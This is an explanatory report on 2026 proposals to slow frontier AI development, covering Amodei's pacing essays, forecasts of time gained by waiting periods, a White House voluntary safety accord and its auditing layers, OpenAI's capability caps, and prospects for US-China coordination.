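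Seven months later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, coordinating limits among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, he also asked for legislation, but he still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

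His main proposal for preserving human control over AI development is that a company wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller-scale research continues and that Amodei has said he will extend the delay if security is not good enough by January.

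Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled how much time these measures would gain. They estimate that a 60–90 day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version would postpone them by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. These are median estimates, with wide uncertainty, from a model of events that have not happened.

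Lifland concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. He and Amodei agree that time is valuable, but disagree mainly about how much time people need and whether the United States can get it alone.

### Who would enforce a slowdown

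At the end of September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding".

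The signatories agreed on 3 December that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each is also to adopt minimum standards for its controls by the end of January 2027 and aim to have its board committee meet by then. These steps could make a dangerous model easier to notice, but they do not oblige anyone to stop building it. An auditor who found a serious problem would report it to a company with strong financial reasons to continue.

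Those reasons have grown. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) named competition, profit and opposition from Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its first public share sale in November, so its managers now have to explain any costly delay to outside shareholders. Independent evaluators would help outsiders judge whether a company was keeping its promises. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi reports that companies are not giving evaluators the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

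NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that, on the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which regulators or the industry could relax as safety measures improved. This would work like an expiry clause, except that the limits would loosen when a test was met instead of on a set date. Much would depend on who designed the test. OpenAI suggests partly using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but a model could meet such a limit and still be dangerous in ways the measure did not capture. Established companies could also set thresholds that suited their own models and kept newcomers out. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that protect them from competition.

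An agreement among American companies would not bind China. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a pause by one company would achieve much less than a verified pause by leading companies in several countries. MacAskill is fairly hopeful about cooperation, because political leaders who are already on top have little reason to want an economy that doubles every six months. Each government could also monitor the other and respond, so cheating once might not bring an advantage. He suggests that the United States could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence and respect China's sovereignty if China let the United States develop it first. Many leaders would rather have 80% of an enormous fortune for certain than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing.

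China would have to trust that promise after losing the means to enforce it. A binding commitment built into the AI systems themselves might solve this problem if each side could inspect the other's systems, but it would also be the kind of permanent arrangement that the delay was meant to postpone. A cruder safeguard would be to leave chip factories and large data centres in several countries, which would give those countries some power to object if the leader broke its word, at least until the leader no longer needed their facilities.
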